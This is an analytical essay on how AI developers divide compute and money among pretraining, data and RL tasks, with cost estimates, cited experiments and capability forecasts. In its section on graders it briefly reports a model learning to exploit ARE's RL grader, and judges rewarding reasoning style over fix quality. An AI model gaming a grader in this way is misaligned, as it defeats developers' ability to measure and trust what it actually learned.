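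A developer can also avoid some of the waste by testing a cheap task before using it. Sixteen trial attempts at $7.50 each cost $120 and are enough to rule out many tasks that are impossible or far too easy. Trials are less useful for finding graders that a model will later learn to cheat, so careful human work is most likely to be worth paying for there.

### What tasks and environments cost

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. Roughly halfway through that year, Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, so the top of the usual range only just reached the bottom of the forecast. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. The interviews don't show what the leading developers paid on average, or how prices moved in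 the second half of the year.

In October 2026, Inc. Russia relayed a Business Insider report that the data company Micro1 pays between $100,000 and $2 million for the internal data of a mid-sized business. Some of that data becomes simulated workplaces for training models. Calculating a price per task would require knowing how many tasks Micro1 gets from each business.

The environment can add to the cost of each task. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. If each copy were used for 200 tasks, the website would add $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy would add $1,500. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a licence that lets the seller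 supply competitors too.

### How large the market is

The best-known figure for the market comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less than that. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion figure with a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, about twice the 2025 amount. The Anthropic figure is about 5 percent of the OpenAI one, but the comparison is between different companies.

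Anthropic's own compute spending is a better comparison. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's filing for a share offering that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 8 percent of a year's spending. This is consistent with the Mechanize argument, because the $5.93 billion also covers pretraining, experiments and employees' use of Claude. If RL on purchased tasks accounted for a fifth of the spending, the tasks would cost about 40 percent as much as the compute used to train on them.

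Chinese developers buy from many of the same suppliers as American developers. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report summarised in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces that figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk also puts the sales at roughly half a billion dollars and says only part of that is for RL environments. It adds that Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work and can avoid wasting compute on bad ones.

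Suppliers' revenues suggest that the wider market for expert data is much larger. TechCrunch, as relayed by Inc. Russia in August 2026, reported annualized revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. These are gross figures for all kinds of data work, so their sum would overstate what developers spend on environments. Micro1's net revenue was only $150 million to $200 million.

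### Whether compute can make the tasks

If models can write useful training text, they may also be able to write tasks, and developers could then use more compute to overcome a shortage of tasks. For coding, much of the process is already automatic. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, begins with 450,000 pull requests, changes that programmers have proposed to projects on GitHub. A filter keeps changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and a program then runs the tests with and without the change. At least one test must fail without the change, every test that failed must pass with it, and tests that passed before must still pass. This process yields 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 percent of the original changes.

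DeepSeek worked at a similar scale, training its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. The count alone doesn't show how much the tasks improved the model.

SWE-smith gets more tasks from each project by breaking code that works. It might ask a model to insert a subtle error, reverse an old fix or remove a loop, and it keeps the result if at least one test now fails. This can produce hundreds of tasks per project. Each task has a solution, because the original code passed the tests.

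Similar methods work for tasks outside coding. AgentWorldModel, a 2026 system that Zhang describes, created 1,000 environments built around databases. In a shop's returns department, for example, the model being trained would look up an order and issue a refund, and the grader would check whether the database ended in the right state. A language model wrote the software for each environment and corrected it when it failed to run. More than 85 percent worked on the first attempt.

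Many generated tasks are still useless for training. Endless Terminals (2026) generates tasks for the Linux command line, has a strong model try each one 16 times, and discards those the model never solves. This removes about half of the tasks that had run successfully. At $1.50 per attempt, as in Mechanize's 2025 figures, the trials would cost $24 per candidate, or about $48 per task kept. Even after adding the cost of building the environments, the total could be far below the $200 to $2,000 that people charge per task.

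But this filter removes every task that the strongest available model can't solve, and those may be the ones a frontier developer most needs. SWE-smith's method partly avoids this, since the original code is a known solution even if no model can find one. It can only produce tasks by damaging existing software, though, and a lot of difficult work consists of creating something new.

Generated tasks should also improve a model on tasks that people wrote, which is a harder test. Zhang reports that RL on Endless Terminals brought large gains on the generated tasks but little improvement on TerminalBench 2.0, which people wrote. The gains transferred much better when the model had first gone through supervised fine-tuning in the same command-line setup. R2E-Gym, which makes tasks from real bug fixes, helped open models score above 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real GitHub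 problems. That score relied on a separate system to choose the best of several attempts, and the test resembles the tasks the models had trained on. Few teams measure how closely their generated tasks resemble the benchmarks they report results on.

Adding more environments also has diminishing returns. For Agent-World, another 2026 system, the average score across four domains roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then flattened. AgentWorldModel showed the same pattern. Once a model has mastered the kinds of tasks a recipe produces, generating another thousand environments from that recipe is therefore a poor use of compute. Agent-World improved further by finding the environments where the model was weakest and generating new tasks that targeted those weaknesses.

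Results so far favour using both generated tasks and tasks written by experts. Programs can supply large numbers of tasks where a test or a database shows whether the model succeeded, while experts are more useful where the result is also hard to judge. Erdil and colleagues had expected developers to move away from generated tasks and pay experts to write tasks instead.

### Why the supply has to keep growing

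*Don't build an RL environment startup* argues that an environment loses nearly all its value once models have the skill it teaches, because those models can then produce unlimited cheap examples of the skill. The head of Halluminate, a start-up that builds environments for financial work, told Inc. Russia that the environments' difficulty has to double about every six to eight months to keep improving the best models. He sells environments, so he benefits if customers believe this. As an example of the current difficulty, one of Halluminate's test tasks requires the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the notes of four meetings, while the terms of the deal keep changing.

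The software may stay useful longer than the tasks. Kourabi and Patel say that developers reuse copies of websites for later models, and a copy of Slack can support harder tasks next year. A developer that has paid for the software therefore only has to keep buying new prompts and graders.

People can write only a limited number of good tasks, and hiring more people doesn't remove that limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may use a language model to write their tasks, and start-ups may use one to build a copy of a website that has too many bugs to be useful for training. A founder also said that the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality.

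Graders that rely on judgement are another weak point. Unlike a test that runs the model's code, a judge that only reads an attempt may reward the way it is written. Zhang cites R2E-Gym, where such judges responded to the style of a model's reasoning instead of the quality of its fix. The developers of ARE, a set of simulated worlds for testing and training models, had to repair their grader after a model learned to exploit it during RL. As AI developers move from coding into consulting or design, more of their tasks will depend on such judges.

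### Work that is hard to repeat

Some tasks are easy to grade but hard to use for RL. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at using websites and desktop software than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item. Part of his answer is that RL needs many attempts from the same starting point. A developer can give each of a thousand copies of a model an identical software project, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout because Amazon would detect and block them.

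Developers pay for a copy of the shop because it solves this problem. Patel expects models to make rapid progress at using software once they can build accurate copies themselves. If he is right, better coding models will make training tasks cheaper to produce in other fields too. Micro1 is trying to make ordinary office work repeatable in a similar way. It supplies a simulation built from a company's documents and messages up to a certain date, so every attempt starts from the same point.

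Some tasks can't easily be repeated for training. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt takes months or years, the result depends on how people react to the model's actions, and nobody can rerun an election with one decision changed. Compute can provide more attempts only where a simulation is accurate enough that success in it means success in the real world.

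### How far skills carry over

Developers hope that training on enough different tasks will teach models general skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, without developers having to simulate everything. Patel calls this an open question. He sees a hint that it may not work in a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models can get worse on inputs longer than those they trained on, but Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

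Some people who sell tasks also doubt how far training in one field improves abilities in others. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over to other abilities less well. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI says that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. Scale AI would sell fewer tasks if training in one field were enough for all the others, so his view is weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with the experiments in which RL on mathematics did little for programming and science, or helped one model and harmed another. Those experiments trained on a narrow set of problems, however, so they can't rule out better transfer from thousands of varied environments.

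The total cost depends heavily on how much training in one occupation carries over to others. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 44 occupations. Suppose a model needs 5,000 tasks to become good at an occupation, and each task costs $1,000 to buy and, by Mechanize's figure, $2,400 in compute. If nothing carries over, 44 occupations require 220,000 tasks, which cost $220 million to buy and another $528 million in compute. If training in ten occupations is enough for all 44, the tasks cost $50 million and the compute $120 million.

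## Dividing a budget when the levers depend on one another

A developer has to divide its money among chips, text and RL tasks. The standard economic rule is to spend until the last dollar on each buys the same gain. If the last dollar on RL buys more than the last dollar on pretraining, the developer should move money from pretraining to RL until the two gains are equal. Past averages are a poor guide to this choice, because RL may have produced most of last year's improvement and still be a bad use of next year's money if additional spending on it now brings little gain.

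Spending on one lever can also change the return on another. Suppose a certain amount of RL adds 10 points to a model with a weak base. If the same RL adds 15 points to a model with a strong base, pretraining and RL are complements, and spending more on one raises the return on the other. If it adds only 5, they are substitutes, and spending more on one lowers the return on the other. If it adds 10 again, the gains are additive, as the gains from better corpora and better model recipes roughly were in Patel and Han's experiment.

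### A worked example

Additive gains are the easiest case to calculate. The split below is an illustration that uses Ord's exchange rates, and nobody has published it as an estimate. Suppose the score rises with the logarithm of spending on both pretraining (P) and RL (R):

score = constant + a × log P + b × log R

The next dollar adds an amount proportional to a/P if it goes to pretraining and b/R if it goes to RL. The two are equal when R/P = b/a, so the best split is:

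RL's share = b/(a + b)

At Ord's rates, a tenfold increase in RL is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. That makes b a third of a, so RL should take a quarter of the training budget. The forum commenter Jacob guessed at better rates for RL, which would raise its share to between 33 and 40 percent.

Under these assumptions, the share doesn't depend on the size of the budget or on prices. If RL FLOPs cost twice as much because chips sit idle during rollouts, the developer still spends a quarter of its money on RL but gets half as many FLOPs.

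The next table shows how much of a budget a wrong split would waste. The right-hand column gives the budget that would produce an equally good model at the best split.

| RL's share of training spending | Equivalent budget at the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 58% |

A developer that puts between 10 and 50 percent of its budget into RL loses at most about an eighth of that budget. xAI seems to have used as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, so by this estimate it lost less than a developer that put 5 percent into RL.

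The example works only if the developer can always find more tasks. On a fixed set of tasks, the gain from another tenfold increase in RL shrinks towards zero, and a quarter of the budget becomes too much to spend on RL. The money for new tasks also has to come out of RL's share. If a task costs $1,000 to buy and $2,400 in compute to train on, then of every $100 in the total budget, about $18 goes to RL compute and $7 to tasks.

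The formula also gives RL the same return on any base model, but a model that never solves a task learns nothing from attempting it.

A larger base model also costs more to run. With ten times as many parameters, each token costs about ten times as much to generate, both for customers and in RL rollouts. RL can also raise running costs by teaching the model to reason for longer. If a developer spends $200 million on training and expects to spend $1 billion on serving customers, a change that raises serving costs by 10 percent adds $100 million, or half the training budget.

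### How pretraining changes the return on RL

Measuring the dependence directly means running RL on many versions of a model that differ only in their pretraining, which is very expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess instead, because small models can learn to play it and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models on records of human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was right. The 36 runs covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and started RL from different points in pretraining.

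They fitted a log-linear law to each run, where f is the score at 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL compute and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. The lower a run's pretraining loss, the higher its f, almost without exception, and g rose with the number of pretraining tokens. A better-trained base model therefore started higher and gained more from RL, so pretraining and RL are complements.

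That result was for puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, g was small for the stronger models because they already had near-perfect scores. A developer who tested only on those puzzles would have concluded that pretraining and RL were substitutes.

Pretraining also seems to affect how far RL can go. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to estimate a ceiling. Across versions of that model, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 percent of puzzles solved, and it was higher for versions with lower pretraining loss.

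The researchers used the fitted law to search for the best split at budgets up to 10²¹ FLOPs. The best share for RL rose from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter model. Under the allocation rule, a 20 percent share means that a tenfold increase in pretraining is worth about four times as much as a tenfold increase in RL, and a 28 percent share means it is worth about 2.6 times as much. Ord's figure of three, which comes from completely different evidence, falls between these two ratios.

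The agreement could easily be luck, since the models were tiny and played only chess. When the researchers predicted the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was about 0.05 in the score, roughly three times the error for the other sizes. They also ran a smaller language test, applying RL to a 1-billion-parameter model at different points in its pretraining on mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. This supports the claim that pretraining and RL are complements, but it doesn't show how best to split a budget between them for language models.

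*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* suggests a reason for the dependence. In its simplified version of RL, the model has to make several decisions in a row and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, the share of attempts that earn a reward is p⁶, where p is the chance of getting each one right:

| Chance of getting each decision right | Attempts that earn a reward |
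|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |

Raising p from 50 to 70 percent through earlier training gives RL over seven times as many successes to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning can also raise p, because it corrects each decision separately. The researchers saw the same effect in a real 1-billion-parameter model learning school mathematics. With RL alone, the model's score stayed near zero at first, but it improved much sooner when some fine-tuning came before RL.

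Pretraining takes the largest share of compute in the analytical model, and RL's share grows when the fine-tuning examples contain more mistakes. In that model, RL's best share eventually falls as the budget grows, whereas in the chess study it kept rising. Neither study counts the cost of obtaining tasks or examples, so we can't tell from them whether a frontier developer's RL share should go up or down.

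### Teaching reasoning before RL

Some of the preparation for RL can take place in midtraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how to divide compute between midtraining and RL in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems so that they could control exactly what a 100-million-parameter model had seen. Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Midtraining and RL both used problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the team varied RL's share of a fixed compute budget.

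For new problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving RL 20 percent of the compute produced the best single-attempt accuracy. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything in training, giving RL 80 percent worked better. Combining midtraining with RL still did 10.8 percent better than RL alone on the hardest problems. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer wants reliability on familiar problems or progress on harder ones.

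In another experiment, the team tested whether RL could carry a skill from problems set in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, to problems set in another, such as teachers in a school. RL failed to transfer the skill when the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. At 1 percent, it worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in the new setting took only two. A developer that left out that 1 percent would have wasted much of its RL budget.

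In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, pretraining models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was pretrained without special reasoning data. For the others, a fifth of the text was worked questions and answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science. After fine-tuning and RL, the model with the broadest reasoning data averaged 56.7 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 37.9 percent for the model pretrained without any.

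Akter and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving the weaker model twice as much fine-tuning data. Its average score after fine-tuning rose from 26.6 to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the lowest-scoring model pretrained on reasoning data. They conclude that later training cannot make up for weak pretraining.

The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. A fifth of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, and doubling a fine-tuning set of 4.8 million examples probably adds far fewer. A fair test of timing would give both models the same reasoning data at different stages. Post-training also seems to have hurt the weaker model. Its average on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro fell from 47 percent before post-training to 39 percent after RL, while the other model's rose from 54 to 65 percent. The team tested the models differently before and after, which may explain some of the drop, but a better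 fine-tuning recipe might have narrowed the gap between the models.

In fine-tuning, data quality mattered more than quantity. Doubling a large, mixed-quality set left the average score unchanged and lowered mathematics scores by about 5 points. Broad data worked best in pretraining, and a smaller set of long, careful solutions in fine-tuning. A developer that buys one collection of reasoning data and uses it the same way at every stage is probably wasting some of it.

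### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL can only make existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and a developer that reaches that limit has to go back to pretraining. If RL can add abilities, it can replace some pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL as practised at the time did not add reasoning capacity beyond the base model's. They compared the share of problems that models solved within k attempts (pass@k) before and after RL, with k from one to hundreds. The RL models solved clearly more problems with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, and the pattern was similar in code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points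 more problems within 128 attempts than its RL version.

Two invented problems show how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has made the model much better at A, and it has lost B altogether.

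Lucky guesses can't explain most of the mathematics problems that a base model solves when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Of 25 such problems that the base model answered correctly at least once, 24 had at least one sound solution. The RL model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain the results in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

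The team tried making the RL model's answers more varied, and in another run used 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8. Both changes helped a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k. By contrast, a model distilled by training on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the base model lacked.

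Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL training would change the result. ProRL (2025), by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known paper to argue that it does. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model solves. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the gains came on artificial reasoning tasks that pretraining hardly covers, while the opposing results came from mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well. So the choice of tasks may matter as much as the length of training.

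Their own experiment supports this. RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered thoroughly. When they used RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones, by up to 42 percent.

The October 2026 study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually did better on mathematics tests with one attempt and worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, an artificial reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent, so an ordinary run can also widen coverage. On a set of competitive programming problems, adding coding tasks to the mathematics training reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024.

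The study explains these results without supposing that RL creates new strategies. If a model uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 percent chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the frequency to once in 100, the model will almost certainly solve the problem within 1,024 attempts, and the problem appears newly solvable. If RL makes the only working strategy much rarer, the problem appears lost. Pass@k at any practical k therefore can't distinguish a new ability from one the model already had but very rarely used.

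That distinction matters less to someone dividing a budget. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 attempts will rarely help a customer who asks once, and RL that makes it common is worth paying for either way. But RL needs an occasional success to learn from, so a strategy the model never uses has to come from pretraining, fine-tuning or distillation.

How the model will be used matters more. In the chess study, RL reliably improved pass@1, while pass@16 barely changed for the larger models and sometimes fell. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on RL. On hard puzzles, RL brought some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen into its top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. A company that gives each customer one answer should therefore put more of its compute into RL than one that plans to generate many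 answers and check them with a program, as when searching for mathematical proofs.

### Where the compute goes in practice

The split between pretraining and RL covers only the runs that produce the final model, and these can be a small part of the total. The figures that Morrison and colleagues published for Olmo 3 allow a rough breakdown. If an hour of experiments caused the same emissions as an hour of final training, the project's energy use divides approximately like this:

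| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 15% |
| Generating and filtering post-training data | 16% |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 69% |

By this estimate, even a perfect division of the final runs would have affected only about a seventh of the energy the project used. Experiments improve the model indirectly, by showing which data and methods to use, and their value depends on the size of the final run. A method that halves the compute needed saves $1 million on a $2 million run and $500 million on a $1 billion run. Experiments and large runs are therefore complements, so a developer that increases one has reason to increase the other.

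Outsiders can't make a similar table for the leading companies. The estimate of Anthropic's compute spending, for example, is a single total for training, research and internal use. Olmo 3 is also a poor guide to how these companies divide their budgets, because its final runs were small and Anthropic and OpenAI don't face the same limits.

### The proposal to spend 80 percent on data

An article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, makes a much stronger claim about the right split. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) recommends that open projects put about four fifths of their compute into selecting, rewriting and generating text. Its argument rests on the compute-efficiency gain from better data, m. A developer can spend the compute this saves on data and still match the old result for the same total. The largest share it can spend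 this way is:

break-even share = 1 − 1/m

The article lists gains of 6x to 9x from several projects. These gains give break-even shares of 83 to 89 percent, so the article recommends a share of 80 percent to leave a margin.

At break-even, data work uses as much of the budget as it saves, so the break-even point is an upper limit on spending and is little help in finding the best amount. If m is 6, a developer that spends 80 percent of its budget on data has a fifth left for training. That fifth achieves as much as 1.2 full budgets would without data work, a gain of only 20 percent.

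The article's own example shows that a smaller share can be much better. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, took about 80,000 H100 hours to develop, including all experiments, which is 1.6 percent of a 5-million-hour training run. The article credits it with a gain of 7.9x. A developer that got this gain for 1.6 percent of its budget would get the results of a budget 7.8 times as large. It should spend more on data only if the gain keeps rising.

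A developer has to use somewhat more compute on data in a large run, because strict filtering removes over nine tenths of the text and the rest soon runs out. Arcee AI used over a million H100 hours to generate more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its Trinity models, which is about a fifth of the compute in a 5-million-hour run. SYNTH, a project that generated its whole corpus from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, put about 95 percent of its compute into data, but the corpus had only 75 billion tokens, so training on it took little compute.

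Some of the gains are also doubtful. The 6x for Olmo 3 comes from comparing its training tokens with those of Alibaba's Qwen3, a model that differs in much more than its data. Gains measured against unfiltered web pages can shrink a lot when the comparison is with a good corpus, as the experiments with rewritten text showed. The article also describes RL as "data compute in disguise", which makes an 80 percent share less radical than the title suggests.

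The article's better argument is that a dataset stays useful longer than a model. Developers were still training new models on FineWeb well after its release in 2024, while a leading model is usually out of date within about a year. When several models use the same dataset, developers can spread its cost across them.

A short calculation, again only an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose that each doubling of data compute raises training efficiency by a constant percentage. The same method as in the RL example then gives the best share for a project that trains one model, and for a project that values ten equally important runs on its dataset, nine of them paid for by others:

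| Gain in efficiency from doubling data compute | Best share, one run | Best share, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 20% | 71% |
| 32% | 29% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 91% |

For a single run, spending 80 percent of the budget on data compute would be right only if every doubling of that compute made training 16 times as efficient, which is far beyond anything in the evidence. For an open project whose dataset ten teams will use, a gain of 32 percent per doubling would justify the same share. A gain of that size is conceivable, but it would have to continue at high levels of spending, and generating more rewrites of the same pages has diminishing returns.

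Datasets also lose value over time. The article acknowledges that facts go out of date, test questions leak into the text, and legal problems can make a collection unusable. Old models, meanwhile, keep some value because developers can use them to rewrite text or teach smaller models. The argument that data keeps its value applies less well to RL tasks, which stop being useful once new models can solve them nearly every time.

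## Turning the estimates into a forecast

A forecaster has to predict how fast models will improve when all the inputs change together. The usual method multiplies two growth rates:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. For efficiency, forecasters often use the 3x a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from released models. They multiply the two to get 15x a year, then assume that the next 15x will improve models about as much as the last 15x did.

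### If the data stopped improving

The 3x annual efficiency gain includes better text as well as better model design. In the small experiment by Patel and Han, six years of better data raised efficiency 12.0x, and six years of better recipes raised it 3.7x. Efficiency gains multiply, so their shares are compared using logarithms, which put data's share of the total at 65.5 percent.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies that share to a growth rate from a different study. Splitting 3x a year in the same proportion gives 2.05x from data and 1.46x from everything else. If data stopped improving, effective compute would grow 7.3x a year (5 × 1.46) instead of 15x, which is 27 percent slower on a log scale. A thousandfold increase would take 3.5 years instead of 2.6.

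The size of the slowdown depends on two uncertain numbers, data's share and the growth in efficiency:

slowdown = data's share × log(growth in efficiency) / log(growth in effective compute)

| Data's share of the efficiency gain | Slowdown if efficiency grows 3x a year | Slowdown if it grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 21% | 31% |
| 65.5% | 27% | 39% |
| 92% | 37% | 54% |

The shares of 52 and 92 percent come from the same experiment. Data's share is 52 percent if the gain from the new recipe is counted first, and 92 percent if the gain from the new corpus is. The 10x is Anson Ho's best guess in his essay for Epoch AI, and it includes post-training. Nobody has measured data's share of the gains from post-training, so the right-hand column is less reliable.

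The example also assumes that developers have enough text. Under the compute-optimal rule, increasing compute 5x each year requires increasing training tokens about 2.2x each year, and the stock of human text can't support that for long. If text ran short, the extra compute would help less, and growth would slow by more than the table shows.

But data are unlikely to stop improving altogether. Even if better filtering stops helping, developers can still rewrite text, pay experts and build RL tasks. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect a stall. They add that much of the progress of the last two years came from RL, so a stall in pretraining would not necessarily stop overall progress.

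### If compute grew more slowly

Compute growth may slow before data improvements do. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5x a year since 2024, half as fast as frontier training compute. Leading companies can outpace chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute growth would depend more directly on total production. Speeding up production would be difficult because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

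Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year according to Epoch AI. A run of more than about nine months is probably a mistake, since a developer could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

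The next table compares some cases, again as an illustration.

| Case | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5x | 3x | 15x | 2.6 |
| Data stop improving | 5x | 1.46x | 7.3x | 3.5 |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip production | 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 3.4 |
| The same, if all efficiency gains depend on scale | 2.5x | 1.87x | 4.7x | 4.5 |
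| Compute slows and data stop improving | 2.5x | 1.46x | 3.7x | 5.3 |

Slowing compute growth to the pace of chip production reduces forecast progress about as much as losing every future improvement in data. The reduction could be larger, because simple multiplication assumes that efficiency keeps growing 3x a year regardless of compute growth. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. If all of the 3x came from using existing methods at larger scale, slower compute growth would also slow efficiency growth, as in the fourth row.

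### The trend a forecast has to match

Any account of what drives progress should fit the record so far. One measure of that record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI explains that only differences between scores are meaningful, because it arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon estimated by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time.

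According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would double about every four months. The November 2026 update still gives 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, which makes the rate since GPT-5 about 15 points a year.

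| Model | Release | Score | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | No |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Yes |

Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, but the other 8 may not all come from RL, because something else was probably speeding progress up before reasoning models arrived. In the table, the best non-reasoning score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose about 11 points in the next. Epoch AI dates the overall acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The early scores, however, have margins of error of several points.

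DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because R1 started from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and came out less than a month later. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, and the 6.6-point gain equals about half a year of progress at the current trend. The gain came from both post-training and the longer reasoning R1 learned from it, so it doesn't measure the effect of RL alone.

If effective compute grew 15x a year while the index rose by 14 points, each tenfold increase added about 12 points. In the example where data stop improving, the index would then rise by about 10 points a year. But the growth in compute is much less certain than the growth in the index. According to Epoch AI, the estimate of 5x a year has a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x, and the largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Better models have appeared since Grok 4 came out in July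 2025, but their developers have not said how much compute they used.

Epoch AI separates the effects of compute and better software by comparing the capability trend with the compute used for each model. This requires a decent estimate of that compute. Suppose effective compute grew 15x over the past year. If training compute grew 5x, then efficiency grew 3x, but if training compute only doubled, efficiency grew 7.5x. The index would look the same in both cases, but developers would depend far more on better methods and data in the second.

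### How much models learn from each example

Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the data experiment with Han, argues more broadly in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data. He doubts that they have become much better at learning from each example. RL fits this view because he treats it as a way to turn compute into data.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. A frontier model trained on 20 trillion to 200 trillion tokens would use 100,000 to a million times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are counted.

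One objection is that evolution did the pretraining for people. Patel replies that the human genome contains about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so genes can't hold as much learned knowledge. Sight and sound might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens to what people learn from, but blind and deaf people get much less of this data and are no less intelligent. Making models larger won't close the gap either, since the Hoffmann formula implies that even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed only about seven- or eightfold.

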